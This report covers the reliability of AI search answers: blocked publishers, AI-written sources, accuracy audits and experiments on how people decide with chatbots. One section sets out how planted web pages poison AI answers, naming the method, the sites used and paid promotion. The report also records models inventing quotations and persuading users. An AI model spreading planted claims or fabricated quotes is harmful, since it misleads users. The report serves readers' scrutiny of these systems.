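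A source may be missing from an AI answer because its publisher blocked the AI company from using it. In tests by Grossman and colleagues, Gemini never cited 21 major publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, *Nature* and *The New York Times*. All 21 had blocked Google from using their pages to train Gemini or support its answers. The block isn't supposed to affect AI Overviews, but sites that used it appeared less often there too. Major news organisations may therefore have covered a story even if Gemini links to none of them.

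Some of the pages that AI answers cite were also written by AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, used detection software to examine the pages they cited on politics, health and the environment. The software classed about 16% of the pages as AI-generated, with the highest share for environmental questions. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate, but a reader who traces a claim to such a page may have found only another unsourced AI answer.

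### Pages written for AI to cite

If an AI answer depends on a few pages, anyone who can get a page among them can influence it. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried this in early 2026. He published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, citing a supposed contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's AI soon presented him as a champion hot dog eater, as he described in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had acted on a tip that people were doing the same thing across the internet.

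Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no searches for the subject, so Germain's page may have been the only one that answered the question. Ordinary search has the same "data void" problem, but an AI answer can turn the lone page into a confident statement.

Liu and colleagues tested planted pages more systematically. They invented a concept and published articles about it on public websites, containing made-up details they could recognise later. Eight of the ten AI search products cited the articles within a week. Once a product began citing them, 63% of answers linked to the articles and 32% repeated the made-up details.

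The method worked much less well on a matter of opinion that people had already written about. Only three products cited the planted articles, and after the first citation, 19% of answers linked to them and 4% repeated their distinctive details. Existing coverage probably reduced the influence of the new articles, although the topics differed in other ways too. The website also mattered a great deal. One article on a site that AI products often cited could have more effect than 20 articles elsewhere, and 40 posts on a self-hosted site had no effect within a week.

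AI products can keep citing a false page after it has been deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, and some products were still citing them when the test ended four days later. The team also paid a marketing company a small fee to promote another invented topic, and one product cited the posts and repeated their contents within an hour of their going up. This was a single purchase, so it shows that such services can work but not how often they do.

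Businesses also rewrite genuine pages hoping AI answers will cite them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Its sellers often promise gains of "up to 40%". Martinez traces that number to a 2023 experiment in which researchers gave a language model five web pages and asked it to write an answer. Adding quotations to one page raised its share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, on a measure that gave earlier text more weight. This is a relative gain of about 41%. The model had already received the page, so the experiment did not test whether a search engine would find it. It also did not test whether anyone would click on it.

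Later tests were less encouraging. In one, only 3 of 54 combinations of technique and subject produced a reliable improvement. In another, which included the search stage as well as the writing of the answer, rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and reduced its final citations by 6%. Martinez concludes that no technique in the survey had a stable effect, across products and over time, on whether AI search finds a page. Pages benefit most from being relevant to the question and near the top of the material that the model receives.

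Grossman and colleagues also doubt that optimisation is dependable, because Google's AI products cite such different pages and AI Overviews change their sources between runs. Liu and colleagues' experiments, published after Martinez had finished collecting studies, do show new pages entering AI answers through ordinary search. The findings are compatible because a planted page can dominate a subject that nobody else has covered, while a rewritten page on a busy subject has to compete with many others, some of which may use the same techniques.

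Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, reports that Google now treats attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam, and cites Cornell Tech research on why the rule is hard to enforce. One common target is the "best of" list in which a company ranks itself first. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, covers an analysis by the search consultant Lily Ray, who found that citations of such lists in AI Overviews have fallen by 38% and that 83% of AI answers that use one leave out the company that wrote it. Schwartz (2026), in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*, reports that Google's John Mueller has warned website owners that its systems will eventually catch up with these tactics.

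A reader can look for signs of a planted source. Liu and colleagues suggest being wary when the cited pages are unusually recent, or when most come from sites where anyone can post. Near-identical articles on several sites are another warning sign, because they may all have the same author. If the link for a product recommendation leads to the manufacturer's own list, it shows only that the manufacturer made the claim.

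## Judging how often AI answers are wrong

Even a claim that matches its linked page can be false, so researchers measuring accuracy must compare AI answers with the facts. Their published error rates range from zero to about half, mostly because they asked different questions and counted different things as errors. Before relying on a rate, a reader should find out who chose the questions, what counted as an error, who scored the answers and which version of the product was tested.

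### Three much-quoted audits

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to four chatbots and collected more than 3,000 answers. The AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of *The New York Times*, whose article also ran in the *Miami Herald* as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* *Introducing NewsBench* presents a test of four chatbots by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models.

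| Audit | Products | Questions | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, May and June 2025 | 30 news questions | Any significant problem | 45% |
| EBU and BBC | The same | The same | An inaccuracy or misquotation that could materially mislead | 20% |
| Oumi | AI Overviews, February 2026 | 4,326 factual questions | A wrong answer to the question asked | 9% |
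| Forum AI | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, published May 2026 | 3,136 prompts on news and consumer topics | At least one factual error | about 30% |

The 45% and 20% figures come from the same 2,709 answers. The broadcasters also scored 353 answers to their own local questions but left them out of both figures.

### How the choice of questions moves the rate

The EBU and BBC started from questions that people had really searched for and kept the 30 that the most broadcasters had covered. They did not try to trick the chatbots. Results varied widely by question. Leaving aside problems with sources, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" An audit of the same chatbots in the same weeks could therefore have reported a rate near 10% if it had used only questions about simple,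 settled facts, or near 50% if it had used only questions about fast-moving stories.

Each question also began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which most people would not add. The EBU and BBC did not mark chatbots down for using other sources, but the instruction may have led some to use unsuitable pages. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical Radio France segment.

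Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers that OpenAI assembled to test models. One question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google's AI Overview gave 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. According to the Miami Herald, Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google".

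Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA result on a fact-checked version that Google made, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. But three points is a third of a 9% error rate. Google's objection about real searches is harder to answer. Someone looking up a shop's opening hours or a symptom is asking a different kind of question, so the 9% doesn't apply. Everyday questions may be easier, but the 9% doesn't count mistakes in the extra facts that a summary adds around its main answer. Oumi also repeated a search several times if no AI Overview appeared, so its sample may include questions for which Google often doesn't show one.

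The error rate can depend on which questions are asked, even within a single audit. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven AI products before the November 2026 midterm elections, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error. Among answers about how, when and where to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

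### What each audit counts as an error

ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), another test using voting questions, reports that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were only incomplete or unclear. About 6% of all answers were inaccurate and another 6% were outdated. The error rate is therefore about 6%, 12% or 29%, depending on whether outdated and incomplete answers count as wrong.

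Some audits don't count incomplete answers as errors. In early 2026, the States United Democracy Center repeated an earlier test of two chatbots on election questions in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, and found that the error rate had fallen to zero. But CyberScoop reports that when the center asked ChatGPT who was running in the primaries for governor, the list was incomplete 88.9% of the time. A voter could miss a candidate this way even if every name on the list was correct.

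The EBU and BBC's 45% figure includes answers with unsupported claims, missing links, poor context or opinions presented as fact. Problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and they explain why Gemini did so badly overall. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of answers, about twice the rate of any other chatbot, but all four chatbots had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%. Counting minor problems as well would raise the overall rate from 45% to 81%.

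Forum AI's 30%, by contrast, counts only factual errors, however small. A share price that is off by a few dollars makes the whole answer count as wrong, and a long answer has more chances to contain such an error. Forum AI also announced that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed, but that figure combines factual errors with partisan slant and poor sources, such as outlets controlled by foreign governments. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) puts the share of election answers with a factual error at nearly 36%. The other 54 percentage points come from answers that failed only on slant or sources.

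Some published scores are not error rates at all. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, tested 11 language models on British public services for the Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London. They had a model write 22,066 questions and reference answers from pages on the government's website, gov.uk. To score an answer, software split it into claims and checked each one against the facts in the reference answer:

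precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference (at most 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a reference contains 8 facts and a model makes 10 claims, 6 of which the reference supports. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.67. The other four claims may be true but missing from the reference, so the score doesn't mean that a third of the answer is wrong.

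Averages can also hide the worst answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest mean score, 0.87. OpenAI's o3 had a lower mean, 0.81, but the highest median, 0.96. Its typical answer matched the government's information almost perfectly, but a minority scored badly enough to pull the mean down. Someone claiming a benefit can't tell whether they got a typical answer or a bad one.

### Who does the scoring

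The EBU and BBC had 271 journalists judge chatbot answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Coordinators at each broadcaster then checked every significant problem the journalists had marked. Broadcasters have an interest in the findings, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work and fear losing readers to AI answers. Results also varied between broadcasters. The German broadcaster DW found significant problems in 53% of the answers it checked and accuracy problems in 29%, compared with 45% and 20% across the whole audit. DW's journalists may have been stricter, or the answers they checked may have been worse.

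Human scoring is slow, and the other audits mostly relied on language models. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether answers were correct and its own model to judge whether the links supported them. It checked both models' judgments by hand on small samples, one of 25 AI Overviews. Oumi sells tools for building such models, so the test also promoted its products.

Forum AI adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time, so they still disagreed on about one verdict in seven. Forum AI found factual errors in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Errors by the judges are unlikely to explain the gap between ChatGPT and Grok, but ChatGPT's 9% could easily be several points too high or too low.

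In the public services test, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the answers and was also one of the 11 models tested. Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. It may also have scored the other models' answers too generously. Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contained on average about 17 more claims than the references. If a reference had 10 facts and the answer had 27 claims, a score of 0.87 would require the judge to find at least 21 of those claims in the 10 facts. This could happen if the answer repeated itself, or if the judge accepted claims that the reference didn't support.

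### The same question every day

Most audits use each question once, but AI answers vary. Google's software can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same search seconds apart. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, therefore put its questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of those questions, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The charity's staff scored the answers by hand.

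Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind any of the sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current or ignored differences between the UK's four nations, and a few contradicted themselves from one day to the next. One chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer to a question it had previously handled well.

A 10% error rate could mean that a chatbot gets the same tenth of questions wrong every time, or that it gets each question wrong one time in ten. Asking again will often expose an occasional mistake, but if the chatbot repeats the mistake, the second answer will seem to confirm the first.

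### From 9% to 51 million wrong answers an hour

*The New York Times* reported that AI Overviews produce tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The calculation uses Google's 5 trillion searches a year and Oumi's error rate:

5 trillion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 9% ≈ 51 million wrong answers an hour

This is right only if every search shows an AI Overview and everyday searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions. Grossman and colleagues saw an AI Overview for 51.5% of a general sample of real searches, and Xu and colleagues saw one for 13.7% of trending searches. The error rate on everyday searches is unknown, so the table below uses both an assumed 3% and Oumi's 9%.

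| Searches with an AI Overview | AI Overviews an hour | Wrong answers at 3% | Wrong answers at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 571 million | 17 million | 51 million |
| 51.5% | 294 million | 8.8 million | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 78 million | 2.3 million | 7.0 million |

A realistic figure is probably between 2 million and 26 million an hour. The range is wide because it combines two uncertain numbers, and the share of searches with an AI Overview also differs between countries.

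These totals are large mainly because so many people use Google, so the error rate is more useful to an individual. If errors were independent, someone who read ten AI Overviews a day would see at least one wrong answer on 26% of days at a 3% error rate, and on 61% of days at 9%.

### Health answers

In a recent audit published in the journal BMJ Open, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 30% of the 250 answers "somewhat problematic" and 19.6% "highly problematic", according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026).

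The researchers deliberately chose areas already prone to misinformation, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, so their results don't show that half of all health answers are wrong. Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the questions were meant to put the chatbots under strain. The experts marked answers down for being incomplete as well as inaccurate. The chatbots did better on closed questions than on open-ended ones. They were tested in February 2025, although the results came out in April 2026.

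Results look much better for ordinary patients' questions about a single disease. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* compares ChatGPT's answers to the same 61 questions in 2024 and 2026. The share of fully accurate answers rose from 86.9% to 93.4%. Four answers changed category, all for the better. Four changes in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in eight, so the improvement is not statistically significant. The four answers that were not fully accurate in 2026 were partly accurate but could have misled a patient on a medical point.

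The two studies don't contradict each other. A patient asking how doctors treat a well-understood cancer will probably get a good answer from a current chatbot. An open question about stem cell treatments is closer to what the BMJ Open audit tested, although newer models might do better now.

### Errors that keep coming back

Outdated facts appear in almost every audit. In May 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was pope, weeks after his death. Copilot gave the date he died in the same answer. Asked about bird flu, Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 to claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. In tests by the British consumer organisation Which?, ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to an advice service that no longer exists.

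AI answers usually read smoothly even when they are wrong, so the wording gives little warning. The subject is a better guide, because an office-holder, deadline, price, death toll or interest rate may have changed since the source page was published. The date on the linked page is worth checking, as is any date in the answer that conflicts with the rest of it.

It is harder to notice when an answer leaves out a local exception, because the answer may be right for someone else. One model in the public services test told a pregnant woman she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available, according to the Open Data Institute. It also gave a small charity a tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines the date. Copilot wrongly told Which? that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when an airline cancels or delays a flight. The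 word "always", or a rule that doesn't name a country, is a reason to check for exceptions. Stating the place and circumstances in the question may also help.

A model can also attribute words to the wrong person or outlet. Claude credited Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier, with two quotations about campaign strategy that the source had attributed to Adelita Grijalva. In the EBU and BBC audit, 12% of the answers that contained direct quotations had a significant problem with them. Gemini put a description of Viktor Orbán in quotation marks, but the words did not appear in its source. The quickest check is to search the linked page for the exact words. If they aren't there, the quotation may be paraphrased or invented.

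Some wrong answers begin with a mistake in the question. Which? asked chatbots about investing a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, although the limit was £20,000. TechRound reports that ChatGPT and Copilot did not notice the planted error and gave advice that could have led the saver to break tax rules. Asking what the limit is, instead of supplying a figure, would avoid the problem.

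Chatbots rarely decline to answer, so users seldom get that warning of a possible error. In the EBU and BBC audit, chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. In the public services test, each model declined at most 1.4% of questions when it was given no example answers.

### Whether AI answers are improving

The BBC ran its own audit a few months before the larger one with the EBU, which allows a rough comparison. Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers to BBC questions with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the earlier round and 237 in the later one, a fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from Gemini and Copilot, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

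The BBC mostly used paid or business versions of the chatbots in the first round and only free ones in the second, which may hide some of the progress. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-changing stories, which may exaggerate the progress.

Oumi's comparison is cleaner because it used the same questions. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved them to Gemini 3. Yet the share of correct answers that the links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the figures shows the combined effect:

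October: 85% × 63% ≈ 54% correct and fully supported

February: 91% × 44% ≈ 40% correct and fully supported

So Google's summaries became more accurate but harder to check. Oumi's standard for support was strict, however. The passages that Google's links pointed to had to back every claim in the summary, and support elsewhere on the page did not count. This may be why Oumi found only 67% of individual claims supported, against 89% in the test by Xu and colleagues, who used the full text of the pages.

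More recent audits suggest that progress depends heavily on the product. In three audits from 2026, about one in ten ChatGPT answers was flawed: 9% in Forum AI's test, one in ten on voting questions in the test for Innovating for the Public Good, and 11% in ISD's. The audits counted different things, so the close match is partly luck. Gardner reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, and once gave registration deadlines in Michigan that were later than the real ones.

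Claude did poorly on news and voting but had a high average in the public services test, perhaps because the subjects differ. Majithia and colleagues tested the models without web search, on rules that mostly change slowly, while news and election questions require a chatbot to find recent pages and read them correctly. They also tested Haiku, the smallest model in the Claude family at the time. A brand's score on one subject is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another. All these figures, except possibly those from the October voting sample, predate the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in autumn 2026.

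### Compared with ordinary search results

An error rate for AI answers is more useful when compared with the rate for the alternative, but few studies measure both. In one that did, *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google*, four physicians rated information about gynaecological cancers on a six-point scale. They gave one of the top two marks for accuracy to 86.9% of GPT-4's responses and 66.6% of Google's. They gave one of the bottom two marks to about 8% of Google's results and none of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also gave more complete answers.

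These doctors rated the material itself, but *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* suggests that what people take away from it can differ. The study assigned Australians to use either Copilot or Google search for eight tasks, such as finding out where to apply for an aged care assessment. Copilot users did better on two tasks, and there was no clear difference on the other six. Several other AI search tools had been much more accurate than Copilot in the study's preliminary tests.

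Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that chatbots also did better than search engines on false stories spread by foreign governments, while AI summaries did worse.

Ordinary search has no single error rate, because accuracy depends on which link a person opens and how well they read the page. A careful reader who goes straight to an official health or election site may do better than any chatbot, while someone who believes the first result they see may well do worse.

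## Making a decision or forming a view from an AI answer

Checking the accuracy of AI answers isn't enough to show how well people decide with them, because readers can catch errors or draw wrong conclusions from accurate answers. To study the effect on people, researchers randomly assign them to do a task with either an AI tool or ordinary search, then compare what they decide, learn or believe.

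### Choosing between two cars

In spring 2023, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service in a city (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, 2025). In each of five tasks, they chose between two SUVs based on which had more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing. Others used an AI tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered from its training, gave no links and did not remember earlier questions.

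The first four tasks were comparisons of popular cars, and the tool usually gave correct information about them. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The tool often gave this car's cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller.

| | Ordinary search | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average searches per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
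| Right choice, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choice, fifth task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The small difference on the first four tasks could be due to chance. But the gap on the fifth is far too large to be chance, even though the group was small and the true figure for AI users could be anywhere from 34% to 61%.

Nobody caught the AI tool's error. Of the 51 people who used the tool, 27 received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24, who make up the 47%, received a right answer because they had worded their questions differently. With only 27 people receiving a wrong answer, the true share who would catch such an error could still be as high as about one in ten.

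Most of the people who were misled after asking a single question had pasted that question straight from the instructions. The 11 people who made four or more searches, enough to ask for each measurement separately, all got accurate answers. Splitting a comparison into its parts may help, and it also shows the reader which figures the conclusion depends on.

Both groups rated their tool about equally reliable, so the people misled by the AI tool apparently did not notice. The search engine often led people to ready-made pages comparing the two cars, an advantage it may not have for other subjects.

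### Colour warnings, second opinions and coaching

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people an AI tool and tested whether coloured warnings would make them check its answers. They used an older model, GPT-3, because its output included the probability it assigned to each figure. One group saw figures with a probability of 50% or less in red. A second group saw those figures in red and the rest in green, and a third saw plain text.

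The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one in the third and final task. The model's first answer on that task was therefore often wrong and marked in red, but asking again would usually produce the right figures. On this task, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red markings and 58% of those who saw both colours.

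The colours worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who saw colours and began by asking for the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up on the second task, when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did on the third task. With plain text, only 2 of 19 such people asked a useful follow-up on either task. More than 40% of the people who saw colours still chose the wrong car.

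Real products would probably gain less. By design, the figures with low probabilities in the experiment were the false ones, but a model can also assign a high probability to a false figure. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that training a model on people's preferences can make its probabilities a worse guide to accuracy.

Checking an AI answer with a second AI opinion can make people judge it less accurately. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers with known errors against a document. They had either the whole document, passages picked out by a simple search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the whole document and judged about as well. They were also fast with the explanations, but they relied on them too much and became less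 accurate. There was some evidence that long answers made this worse.

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tested a chatbot that suggested ways to check sources but would not answer people's health questions. They gave each of 261 people one of three questions that reviews of the medical evidence had already clearly answered, such as whether traction helps low back pain. One group saw ten links, another saw the links below an AI summary, and a third had the links, the summary and the chatbot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the summaries, and the researchers instructed it to give the wrong answer whenever someone searched for the answer directly.

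The coach did not significantly increase the share of people who answered correctly, and it did not lead them to search more. Chatting took time away from opening pages, and people also tended to favour positive information about a treatment. Many found that the coach's questions conflicted with their wish for a quick answer. The coach couldn't see what they had searched for or clicked on, so one with that information might help more.

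### When AI answers help overall

Whether someone decides better with AI depends on three numbers:

- *a*, the share of AI answers that are right
- *c*, the share of wrong AI answers that the person catches and corrects
- *s*, the share of questions the person would get right with ordinary search

If the person accepts every right answer, then:

accuracy with AI = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

AI helps when this is greater than *s*, which means that:

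*a* > (*s* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

In a hypothetical example, an AI tool answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and its user corrects 2 of the 10 errors, for a total of 92 right answers. If the same person would have got 85 right with ordinary search, using the tool adds seven right answers. If they would have got 95 right with search, using the tool leaves them with three fewer, and they would need to correct half of its errors to match search.

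The next table shows how accurate the AI has to be to match ordinary search. The 93% comes from the fifth car task, and the other inputs are illustrative.

| Share of AI errors caught | Person gets 70% right with search | Person gets 85% right | Person gets 93% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 85% | 93% |
| A quarter | 60% | 80% | 91% |
| Half | 40% | 70% | 86% |

Some of these combinations are unlikely. Someone who gets only 70% right with search probably won't catch half of an AI tool's errors, because catching errors takes the same skill as searching. Weak searchers may still gain the most from AI, since a tool that is right 80% of the time would help them even if they never caught a mistake. A strong searcher who stops checking would be less accurate with the same tool.

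In the car experiment, the AI group chose correctly about 86% of the time across all five tasks, and the search group about 92%. At the measured rates, the groups would have tied if about one task in 16 had been like the 4Runner comparison, instead of one in five. But that estimate depends on the AI group's three-point lead on the easy tasks, which may be due to chance. If there was no real lead, including any tasks like the 4Runner comparison would make AI users less accurate overall.

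The comparison involves time as well as accuracy, because the AI tool also saved about 1.8 minutes a task. In the invented example where people using AI get three fewer answers right in 100, they would save three hours at that rate, or an hour for each extra mistake. Many people would accept that when choosing a film, but not when working out a child's dose of medicine.

All three numbers must come from the same kind of question. Oumi's 91% accuracy for AI Overviews shouldn't be compared with the 93% for car buyers, for example, because Oumi used hard trivia questions that many people would also get wrong with ordinary search. The formula also leaves out people who reject right answers. If the user in the example wrongly rejected 5% of the tool's right answers, they would lose another four or five points.

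### Learning a subject

Someone who wants to understand a subject may need more than a correct answer. Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from AI with learning from web search in seven experiments with 10,462 people, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Melumad describes the usual procedure in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025). People spent as long as they liked learning about a topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, from either a chatbot or Google's links, and then wrote advice on it for a friend.

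infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that people who used AI to learn about a topic felt they had learned less than people who used web search. They also put less effort into the advice they then wrote, which was shorter and more generic and contained fewer facts. In one experiment, 1,501 other people who didn't know how the writers had learned about the topic found the AI users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

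The difference remained when Melumad and Yun put the same facts in the chatbot's answer and the search results, so it was not only because the chatbot gave people less varied information. It also remained when everyone used Google but some learned from an AI Overview instead of ordinary results. Adding links to a chatbot's answers did not help, because people who had read a summary had little motivation to open them. Melumad's explanation is that people learn by finding, reading and combining sources themselves.

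However, the advice participants wrote is an indirect measure of their knowledge. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that their pay did not depend on the quality of the advice, and that someone who puts little effort into writing may know more than they wrote.

Findings from education are more favourable. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, which pool the results of many studies, and reports that using language models tended to be associated with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. Bink and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which people who had AI alongside ordinary search learned more in the short term, although they opened fewer results.

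Part of the disagreement may come from how people used the tools, since practising with a chatbot is different from reading one summary and stopping. But feeling engaged is a poor guide to whether someone has learned. In a study described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than those who studied in traditional ways, yet scored lower on a test.

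Melumad recommends AI for quick factual questions but not as the only source for someone who wants deep knowledge of a subject. One way to check for that knowledge is to try explaining the subject without looking at the answer.

### Questions that lean one way

People often put their existing beliefs into a question without meaning to. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this, with 9,906 people. In one, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search term to find out more. Those who thought it was healthy tended to ask about benefits, and those who thought it was unhealthy tended to ask about risks. Only 8% said they were trying to confirm what they believed.

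To test whether the wording of a search changes people's views, Leung and Urminsky assigned people one of two opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Some searched Google. In a separate study, 774 people read ChatGPT's answer to one of the searches (it was running on GPT-3.5 at the time). The table shows how far apart the two groups' beliefs were afterwards, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary.

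| Topic | Gap after Google results | Gap after a ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |

ChatGPT's answers left people less divided on nuclear energy than Google's results did, but more divided on crime. The comparison is rough because the samples were different. ChatGPT's answers also mentioned the opposing view, though this doesn't cancel out the slant of the question. When asked about the health benefits of caffeine, for example, ChatGPT added that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat.

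The wording of a search can also affect what people do. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then choose an energy drink to take home. Among those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

Searching again did not clearly help. In a study of 130 people, those who made a second search of their own held on to their initial beliefs at least as strongly as those who searched only once. It worked better when people considered, before searching, how the opposite search might have changed their view. This reduced the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

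A chatbot can also answer a broader question than the one asked. Leung and Urminsky studied 793 people who asked how age affects mental ability. Half received the most relevant answer, and half received one that covered several perspectives. The second group ended up with a more positive view of ageing and rated the answers just as useful and relevant. The study did not test whether these views were more accurate, and a balanced answer can mislead when the evidence is mostly on one side. Still, asking "What are the health benefits and risks of caffeine?" is an easy improvement on asking about only the benefits or only the risks.

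### Summaries that lean one way

An AI summary can also favour one side even when the question is neutral. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about one of four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle of the page that stressed either benefits or harms. The table compares the views of people who saw a summary with those of people who saw none, again in standard deviations. A minus sign means that people who saw a summary had a less favourable view.

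| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 (could be chance) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (could be chance) | −0.23 |

Xu, Dash and colleagues found no reliable difference when they directly compared the effects of summaries about harms and summaries about benefits on intentions and policy support. Summaries about harms appeared to have more influence, but this may be due to chance.

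The effect on one person is modest, but people who read about benefits and people who read about harms ended up about half a standard deviation apart in attitude, close to the gaps Leung and Urminsky found with ChatGPT. If the effect lasts, a summary read by millions of people could noticeably shift public opinion through what it emphasizes.

Summaries at the top of the page influenced attitudes more than those in the middle, though the difference was clear only for summaries about harms. Position had no detectable effect on intended behaviour or policy support. Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the issue, and people who already trusted AI were generally easier to sway. A reader new to a subject can guard against this influence by checking whether the summary covers both benefits and harms, and by reading a few ordinary search results before forming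 a view.

Conversation can be more persuasive than a fixed text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a model instructed to change their minds. GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further in conversation than with a single written message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. The extra movement was about three or four points on a percentage scale. Chatbots normally have no such instructions, so the results apply more to those deliberately built to persuade.

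### Medical decisions

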